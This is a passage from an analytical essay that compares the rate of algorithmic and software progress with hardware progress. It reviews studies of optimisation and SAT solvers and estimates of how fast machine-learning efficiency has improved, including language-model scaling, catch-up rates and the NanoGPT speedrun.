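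Old software was surprisingly hard to find. The source code of the well-known solver siege seems to be lost, and another solver, BerkMin, survived only as a program that wouldn't run on a modern system. Fichte and colleagues wrote that the search "feels like digging through a burnt library". They had no immediate plans to repeat the experiment, partly because a second contest might encourage developers to tune new solvers for old machines.

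### Twenty years of optimisation solvers

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured progress in linear and mixed integer programming after the period covered by the White House example. They ran leading commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, and for each problem compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran an old solver on both an 870-megahertz Pentium III and the modern computer.

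| | Factor | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Software, linear programs | 9 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Software, mixed integer programs | 50 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Measured in doublings, software gains were about 73 percent as large as hardware gains for linear programs, which is within Grace's range, and 131 percent as large for mixed integer programs, which is above it. Both software and hardware improved more slowly than in the White House example.

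Speedups on individual problems varied widely around the averages. Koch and colleagues listed nine problems that they had solved with old software on the old machine and with new software on the new one, and the total speedup ranged from a factor of 33 to 43,725. Solvers handle whole-number requirements by splitting a problem into cases, and the largest gains came where better methods made most of the cases unnecessary. On the problem with the largest gain, the old solver went through 28,354 cases and took more than 32 hours, while the new one needed a single case and finished in under three seconds.

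Koch and colleagues believed that their averages considerably understated progress in algorithms. For 149 problems in a standard collection, none of the old solvers found the answer within 24 hours, so nobody knows how long they would have taken. The researchers pointed out that they could have produced any speedup they liked by including more such problems and running the old solvers for longer. They reported these problems separately.

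There were also biases in the other direction. Developers had tuned the newer solvers on public test problems, including some in the study. Problems also enter the collections partly because they were once difficult, so the collections leave out many that solvers handled easily from the start.

Earlier studies of CPLEX, which Koch and colleagues reviewed, show the same gap between ordinary and difficult problems.

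| Type of problem and period | Number of problems | Average software speedup | Speedup on large or hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1997–2001 | 677 | 2.3 | more than 20 |
| Mixed integer, 1997–2002 | 758 | about 12 | 528 |
| Mixed integer, 2002–2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | up to 78.6 |

Another study they reviewed casts some doubt on the yearly doubling that Grace reported for mixed integer programming. Doubling every year from 1991 to 2007 would have made CPLEX about 65,000 times faster. But when Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, he found an average speedup of only 67.9 times.

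The time limit probably explains much of the difference. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and the 1991 version solved 15 percent of the problems in that time. When a solver runs out of time, researchers usually record the limit as its solving time, so a problem that would have taken the old version a year counts as taking eight hours. This probably affects Grace's figures less, because they came from speedups between successive versions, which can finish many of the same problems.

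The larger figures have been repeated more widely. Review of Economics (2012) quotes the White House report's estimate of a 30,000-fold improvement in mixed integer programming between 1991 and 2008. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses mixed integer programming solvers, gives a 780,000-fold improvement from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware.

Later work has extended these results more than it has replicated them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the literature on progress in common computer science problems as small but growing, and relies on several of the studies above. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the improvement in mixed integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. That range includes gains from hardware, and part of the evidence for it is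 Koch and colleagues' study.

The hardware that solvers use has changed. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors in 2020, because these chips work best on dense tables of numbers and the tables in optimisation problems are mostly zeros. Researchers have since developed linear-programming methods that suit graphics processors. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a solver that uses one of these methods. It was three to four times faster than its predecessor on a standard set of 49 problems at low precision, and 6.8 times faster when another program simplified the problems first.

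### Why would the two rates be similar?

Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, thought the similarity between hardware and algorithm progress needed explaining. He noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a few huge companies develop hardware in a tightly coordinated way, while many small groups work on algorithms and copy one another. Yet the two rates of progress seemed to be well within a factor of two of each other. Besides the White House example, he quoted a claim that over 25 years, hardware improvements had sped up solving certain sparse systems of equations by four orders of magnitude, and software improvements by six.

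He suggested two ways in which hardware might determine how fast algorithms improve. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to test more of them. Or they may already know better algorithms that aren't useful until computers are larger. Such an algorithm might have a large fixed overhead, which makes it slower on small problems but faster on big ones. A commenter supported this second idea with the programmer Rob Pike's rule that fancy algorithms are slow when the input is small, and the input is usually small.

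The time-leap experiment bears on the second explanation. On a computer from 1999, new SAT solvers solved 94 problems and old ones solved 53, which suggests that the new solvers weren't better only because computers had improved. Better computers may still account for some of the progress, as MapleSat19's poor result suggests. The experiment also can't rule out that researchers needed fast computers to discover the new methods, since an algorithm that took years of testing on modern machines may still run well on an old one.

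Processors were no longer getting much faster at doing one thing after another, so Hanson also predicted that progress in step-by-step algorithms would slow while algorithms that do many things at once kept improving. Linear programming fits this fairly well. Its software gains were huge before 2004 and modest afterwards, and new methods for graphics processors have recently brought further speedups. However, the slowdown may have happened because researchers had used up the easiest improvements by 2004, and a single field is a weak test of the prediction.

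Hanson may have had less to explain than he thought, because his figures came mostly from fields with impressive gains, or from Grace's survey, which drew on fields with good data. Sherry and Thompson found that about half of algorithm families had barely improved, although hardware had improved for all of them, so if faster hardware does produce better algorithms, it does so very unevenly.

### Famous cases and typical ones

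In SAT solving, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which problems are chosen. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected problems to illustrate the field's fast progress, and Grace reproduced his figures. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times, though it is unclear how much of this came from hardware. In the competitions a few years later, solving times fell by 19 percent a year. Even Marques-Silva's list includes a problem that no solver had finished by 2001 within the 3,000-second limit.

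Optimisation solvers have also attracted attention because companies pay for them and each commercial release gives researchers a dated version to test. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI paper with the AlexNet result, describes solver progress over 21 years as the largest measured efficiency gain that its authors knew of in any related field over that period. They cautioned that the head of Gurobi, which sells a solver, had designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. But they thought the benchmark's time limit had made the early solvers look better than they were, so the estimate was probably conservative for the problems tested.

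So the public may underrate software progress, even though the best-known examples overstate it. Software has produced a ninefold gain in linear programming since 2001, which anyone crediting only hardware would miss. But projecting the White House rate forward from 2001 would have given a speedup from software of more than 700,000 times by 2020.

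## How fast has machine-learning software improved?

Machine learning looked like the slowest field in Grace's survey, which measured its progress in percentage points of accuracy. Later studies measure how much less computation systems need each year to reach the same result. By that measure, machine learning seems to be among the fastest-improving kinds of software on record. But recent estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, and several have error bars wider than that range.

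If the computation needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 / log₂ g months. At 3 times a year that is every 7.6 months, and at 10 times a year it is every 3.6 months. Moore's law corresponds to a g of about 1.4. The same factor determines how effective compute grows. After t years,

effective compute = computation used × g^t

If a developer's computation grows fourfold each year and its software improves threefold each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two.

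### The least computation for a fixed score

One way to measure g is to choose a score that some early system reached, then find each later system that reached it with less computation than any before it. If their computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the slope of a fitted straight line gives the yearly factor.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much less computation later networks needed to be trained to AlexNet's accuracy. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one did as well, and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes through the training images where AlexNet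 had needed 90, and about half as much arithmetic per pass. Together, these savings reduced the training computation 44-fold over seven years. That is equivalent to halving it every 16 months, or improving efficiency about 1.7 times a year.

Progress was faster on other tasks. The computation needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years for translation, 8-fold in one year for the game of Go, and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures mostly reflect the work of single research groups.

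The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the score that networks must reach. An old network can reach an easy score with a little extra computation, so newer ones don't look much better. If only today's best networks can reach the score, an old one might need an enormous amount of computation, and nearly all the improvement seems to come from software. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the choice of score could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by around a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown had tried only one other score, the higher accuracy of a network called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, which is reassuringly close to 16.

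The method also leaves out the improvement from AlexNet itself, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure might greatly understate progress as a result.

### Was AlexNet a wasteful baseline?

In an online discussion of the 44-fold result, one commenter called it ridiculous to treat the figure as a general gain in algorithms. The commenter compared this to starting with an uncompressed photograph and counting every smaller version of the file as software progress, even though good compression programs already existed. They argued that AlexNet did a lot of needless arithmetic, and that known techniques for making networks sparse (leaving out many of their connections) could have removed much of it.

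Hernandez and Brown's own account partly supports the objection. They attributed a factor of at least 4.3 in the gain to sparser designs. They also noted that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and that stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. They smoothed the training schedule of every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

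Still, AlexNet was the best system of its day, unlike the slow Python program in Wentworth's matrix test. The newer networks were also at a disadvantage, because their designers had aimed for higher accuracy and hadn't tuned them to match AlexNet's accuracy with little compute. So a gain of 30- to 44-fold seems a fair measure of how much the best method for this one task had improved. It is weak evidence about algorithms in general, as the commenter said.

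The commenter also objected that cutting the number of operations doesn't cut the running time by the same factor. Dollar costs can diverge from operation counts even more. In less than a year, entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold saving. The computation needed for that accuracy fell only 10-fold in four years. The dollar saving also came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

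### Fitting performance to computation, data and date

The other main method is statistical. Researchers collect many systems and record each one's performance, training computation, amount of training data and release date. They choose a formula that relates these quantities and find the coefficients that fit best. The coefficient on the date gives the estimated effect of a year of software progress on performance.

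Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition, starting from a collection of 124 models. Their formula includes a term for effective compute, on a logarithmic scale:

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(computation)

One year of progress raises C by b. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply computation by e^(b/c), so e^(b/c) is the yearly factor. A similar term covers training data. Accuracy depends on both computation and data, so a shortage of either limits it.

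Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. This means it halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. The earlier figure of 16 months lies inside that interval. According to Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms and more computation each contributed about 45 percent of the progress in image classification, and more data contributed the other 10 percent.

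The two vision studies used different kinds of evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu took results from the original papers, because a network rebuilt years later may benefit from newer code libraries. They also left out networks designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose first author was Anson Ho of Epoch AI, applied the statistical method to language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

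loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here N is the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since the start date. E is the loss that no model can get below. The two exponential terms shrink with time, so a later model can reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less text. The fit gave an improvement factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI reports a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated on updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

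### When laboratories have different software

In the formula for language models, software quality depends only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this could badly distort the estimate, because laboratories choose how much computation and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

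If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates software progress. The opposite error can occur if a laboratory with much better algorithms beats its rivals with a modest amount of data and sees no reason to use more. In that case the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates software progress.

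To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated models with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of software progress at 45 percent a year. The method's estimate was 16.5 percent when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

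The 2024 study may have overestimated the rate of software progress. It put the exponent β in the formula at about 0.04, but experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress in using data equals q divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high.

"Nine times" refers to the rate of exponential growth. If the whole estimate of 3 times a year were too high by that much, the true figure would be about 13 percent a year, and computation needs would halve only every five or six years. Hardware would then have improved much faster than software. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

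I doubt the full correction is right. Whitfill called it very much a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the size of the language models in its dataset. A later paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker again estimates progress at about 3 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 40, according to Epoch AI. But the underlying problem affects nearly every estimate that relies on models companies chose to build. Whitfill would prefer an experiment in which researchers assign the algorithms or the computation at random.

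### One scale for many benchmarks

Language models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), often within a year or two, so a single benchmark can't show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

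score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 percent. Many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, so the fit could place them all on one scale. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

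To separate software from computation, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

capability = k × log(computation) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models within a family, such as the four sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which share algorithms and data. They then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Since k averaged 0.168, the yearly factor was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

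Comparing models within a family avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because those models share their software. But Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, with twelve models in all. The Llama 2 models suggested that software improved by a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models suggested a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the second figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

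They also analysed the data in other ways.

| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from model families, tracking the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from model families, tracking the models with the best software | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, tracking the most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, tracking the models with the best software | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
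| One regression on computation and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Least computation for a fixed capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

Much of the disagreement arises because computation and software improved together. Later models have both more computation and better software, so estimating k from all models at once attributes some of the gains from software to computation, which makes the software estimate too low. The single regression is meant to separate the two, but the data provide little information for doing so when both rise together.

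Ho and colleagues also found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. With computation held fixed, software would have added about 0.3 a year, roughly half the total. Because k is so uncertain, software's contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Catching up with existing models

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the fixed-score method on language models from 2023 to 2025. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and most of the computation estimates came from Epoch AI's database. Scher drew a separate line for each of several scores, five points apart. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed to reach a given score. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.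 These rates correspond to halving times of about three months and two months.

These estimates measure how quickly developers can match an existing model with less computation. Such catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers try to build something more capable than any existing model. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Scher included distilled models because new models usually can learn from older ones. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training computation, but including them changed the result only from 6 to 5.

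The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. The largest was for models scoring at least 45. The first to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. Scher points out that software had not actually improved that much in a week. Without this score, the weighted average falls from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 seems a better guide.

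Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the paper with Ho, criticised the result in the comments. He first argued that it depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which he thought used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median. Shah conceded the point but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. He agreed, though, that 3 times a year was too low for catching up.

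Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts of how much less computation a developer would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, a year after its release in September 2025. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate is that the computation needed to catch up falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### What falling prices suggest

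Researchers can use prices to measure software progress without knowing how much computation went into training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token. On science and mathematics tests, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models with the best performance for their price.

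Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so companies can't easily charge much more than the cost of the hardware. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year.

Unlike the other estimates, which cover training, this figure is for the cost of running models. Progress also varied a lot with difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the price of a top-level score fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range of scores fell only 1.7-fold. Although a given score became cheaper to reach, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning.

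*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three halving times: 7½ months from Gundlach and colleagues, 8 months from the 2024 study of language models, and 6 months from a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The match is less impressive than it looks, since the first figure concerns the price of running models, the second concerns their pre-training, and the third is a guess.

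### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates for language models are below. Some of them differ because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 (95% interval 2 to 40) | 7.6 months |
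| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, across many benchmarks | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running models, 2024–2025 | About 3 | 7.6 months |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's essay | All training, including post-training | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

Undisclosed training computation can bias the trend as well as add noise. Scher had no good estimate for OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's group and plausibly used less computation. Without it, the line started too high and looked too steep. Errors in the fixed-score method don't cancel out either, because underestimating a model's computation can create a false record, while overestimating it usually has no effect. Scher's first attempts gave about 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures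 for a couple of models.

With so few models, release dates can also produce absurd estimates of the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Benchmarks are another source of error, because developers may train their models to do well on the popular ones. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ones they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is small next to a yearly gain of 0.55 and could be due to chance. Scher's index may have a larger bias. It gives a lot of weight to recent tests of how well models use software tools. Hardly anyone trained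 models for such tests in 2023, so older models look weaker on the index than on the tests of their own time.

Most estimates also miss much of post-training, where many recent improvements have happened. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But these models use more computation each time they answer, which offsets part of the gain, and estimates based only on training computation don't include this increase.

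Ho's figure of tenfold a year is a judgement that tries to allow for all this, and he admits that it might change from day to day. His main argument is that several methods suggest that software improves severalfold each year. He also cites a direct comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same amount of training computation. The newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

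The estimates are less independent than Ho's argument requires, though. He was the first author of both the 2024 study and the one that combined benchmarks, and Scher and the second study both relied on Epoch AI's computation figures. The price-based estimate is more independent and is one of the lowest. "Several times a year" seems reasonable for recent language models, but we can't tell from the evidence whether the yearly factor is 3 or 10. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work that runs to September 2026, has no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

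How much of this comes from new algorithms, rather than better data or larger scale, is a separate question.

### Hardware over the same years

By nearly all of these central estimates, software has improved faster than hardware has become cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the 44-fold gain in image recognition amounted to 5.5 doublings, compared with 3.5 from Moore's law. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months is less than half the two years Moore's law takes. A factor of 3 a year is about 1.6 doublings a year, roughly three times the rate of Moore's law. But in most of the older fields that Grace studied, software had at best kept pace with hardware.

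Moore's law is only a rough stand-in for the price of AI chips. Gundlach and colleagues used price trends for the chips themselves and still found that algorithms contributed more than hardware to the fall in prices in 2024 and 2025. If software accounts for a factor of 3 in a total 5- to 10-fold decline, hardware and competition together account for a factor of about 1.7 to 3.3.

As computation got cheaper, AI developers also bought far more of it. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the computation in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Software had become 25 times more efficient by then, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 7.5 million. Moore's law would account for only an 8-fold increase in computation over those six years. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from spending more money and running more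 chips at once. Software had improved more than the price of hardware, but both gains were far smaller than the growth in the amount of hardware developers used. This may be why so many people credited the progress to computation alone.

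## How much of the measured gain comes from new algorithms?

At the rate estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the computation needed to train a language model to a given loss fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. In small models, everything they tested reduced the computation needed by less than 10-fold in total. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. If so, developers got much of the gain by training larger models rather than from a long series of new algorithms.

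### Taking a modern model apart

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They swapped one modern component for an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because every version could reach it.

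| Newer component | Older component | Saving from the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters in training | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

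Multiplying these savings together would overstate their combined effect. When the researchers reversed four such changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, compared with the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. An old component may do unusually badly among modern ones, which the researchers compare to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

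The largest single change was the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Before that, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer can use any earlier piece directly. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues used other papers' estimates for inventions that were hard to test on small models. They assigned a factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also included a factor of 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

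### Why the gain grows with computation

The researchers looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same text and plotting loss against the logarithm of computation. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the efficiency gain. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply, so the curves moved apart and this gain grew with the amount of computation.

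According to figures Epoch AI quotes from the paper's first version, a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much computation, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP the factor was 26. Raising computation 30-fold therefore made the gain about 4 times larger, or 2.6 times larger for each tenfold increase. If the gain kept growing at this rate up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget the researchers assumed for 2023, it would reach almost 6,000.

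The current version of the paper fits each curve with the formula

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is the training computation, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for this text. The exponent α determines how quickly loss falls. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computation shows that

gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39

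If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. The smaller improvements since 2017 nearly fit this case. A Transformer built with early components had an exponent of 0.089, so the newer components barely changed the exponent.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided training computation between a larger model and more text. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed amount of it, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With ten times the computation, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind published a correction, named after its model Chinchilla, under which the developer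 would use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula for loss to calculate the benefit of this change, rather than training models to measure it.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

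The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings. A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000, which the researchers suggest may come from better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions.

Algorithmic progress was much slower for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, while Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement in ten years. So software may have outpaced hardware in machine learning only for developers with large budgets.

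### Choosing a starting point

A gain that depends on scale can make software seem to improve even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year by the same method, using more computation each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold. Both calculations are correct, so a yearly rate of progress means little without the older method used for comparison.

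Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks this explains most of the fast rate in the 2024 study. He imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. If their advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, he argues, the study's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

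One commenter doubted that the method would make this mistake, because the study included many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of computation. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same computation, the fit should find no progress. That seems right in principle, but the commenter conceded that later models in the data also tended to use more computation.

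### Extrapolating from small models

The 3,360-fold figure depends on extrapolating the curves over about five orders of magnitude, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, far below the budget for 2023. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's essay, calls this heroic and adds that scale-dependence might change with scale. His impression from talking to Gundlach was that the team couldn't afford larger experiments. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors.

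Extrapolating this far also turns small errors in the slope into very large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total ranged from 485-fold, which would explain very little of the 22,000, to 35,860-fold, which would explain all of it.

The paper's total is unstable across revisions. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930-fold. In the November 2026 version they roughly halved it, even though they raised the gain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP from 6.3 to 7.9. A factor of two is small compared with the range in the sensitivity test, and the two big changes dominated in both versions. But the earlier version's close match to 22,000 was probably partly luck.

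The LSTM curve may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Poor tuning can make a method look worse than it is. For example, people long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until a study found that good settings nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the LSTMs' learning rates (the size of the steps in training) and checked that a second layer didn't help, but they acknowledge that better settings could reduce the Transformer's advantage or even change the slopes.

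All this makes the experiments better evidence that gains grow with scale than evidence for any particular total.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a more direct record of progress at one scale. Contestants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI coding assistants to estimate how many operations each record run took. By these estimates, the number had fallen about 30-fold.

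Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold, which suggests that studies counting FLOP don't miss much. However, the contest's first program already used the chips efficiently. For an earlier comparison, Gundlach used the largest GPT-2 model. It cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10 in the price drop, and fewer operations explain a factor of about 3. The rest, a little over 2-fold, could come from better use of the chips, although Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

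He puts the rate of progress at about 1.6 times a year by treating the 30-fold gain as seven years of progress, from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026. The contest began only in 2024, so if its contestants had produced the whole gain themselves, the rate would be more than 5 times a year. The slower figure makes sense to the extent that they were collecting methods other people had found since 2019, but they also introduced new ones, such as the Muon optimiser.

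Tuning to the contest probably inflates the gain too. A learning-rate trick that works for one small model may be useless for a larger one, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the winning changes are unlikely to scale. But because the contest uses a fixed, small model, it also can't measure gains that appear only at large scale.

From 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, the speedrun rate implies a total gain of 6.8-fold, while the Origin paper's experiments predict 2.9-fold. The paper also implies a rate of 1.58 times a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which seems to agree with the speedrun result but includes the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach suspects that the speedrun overstates progress and that the paper missed some inventions.

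### Better data

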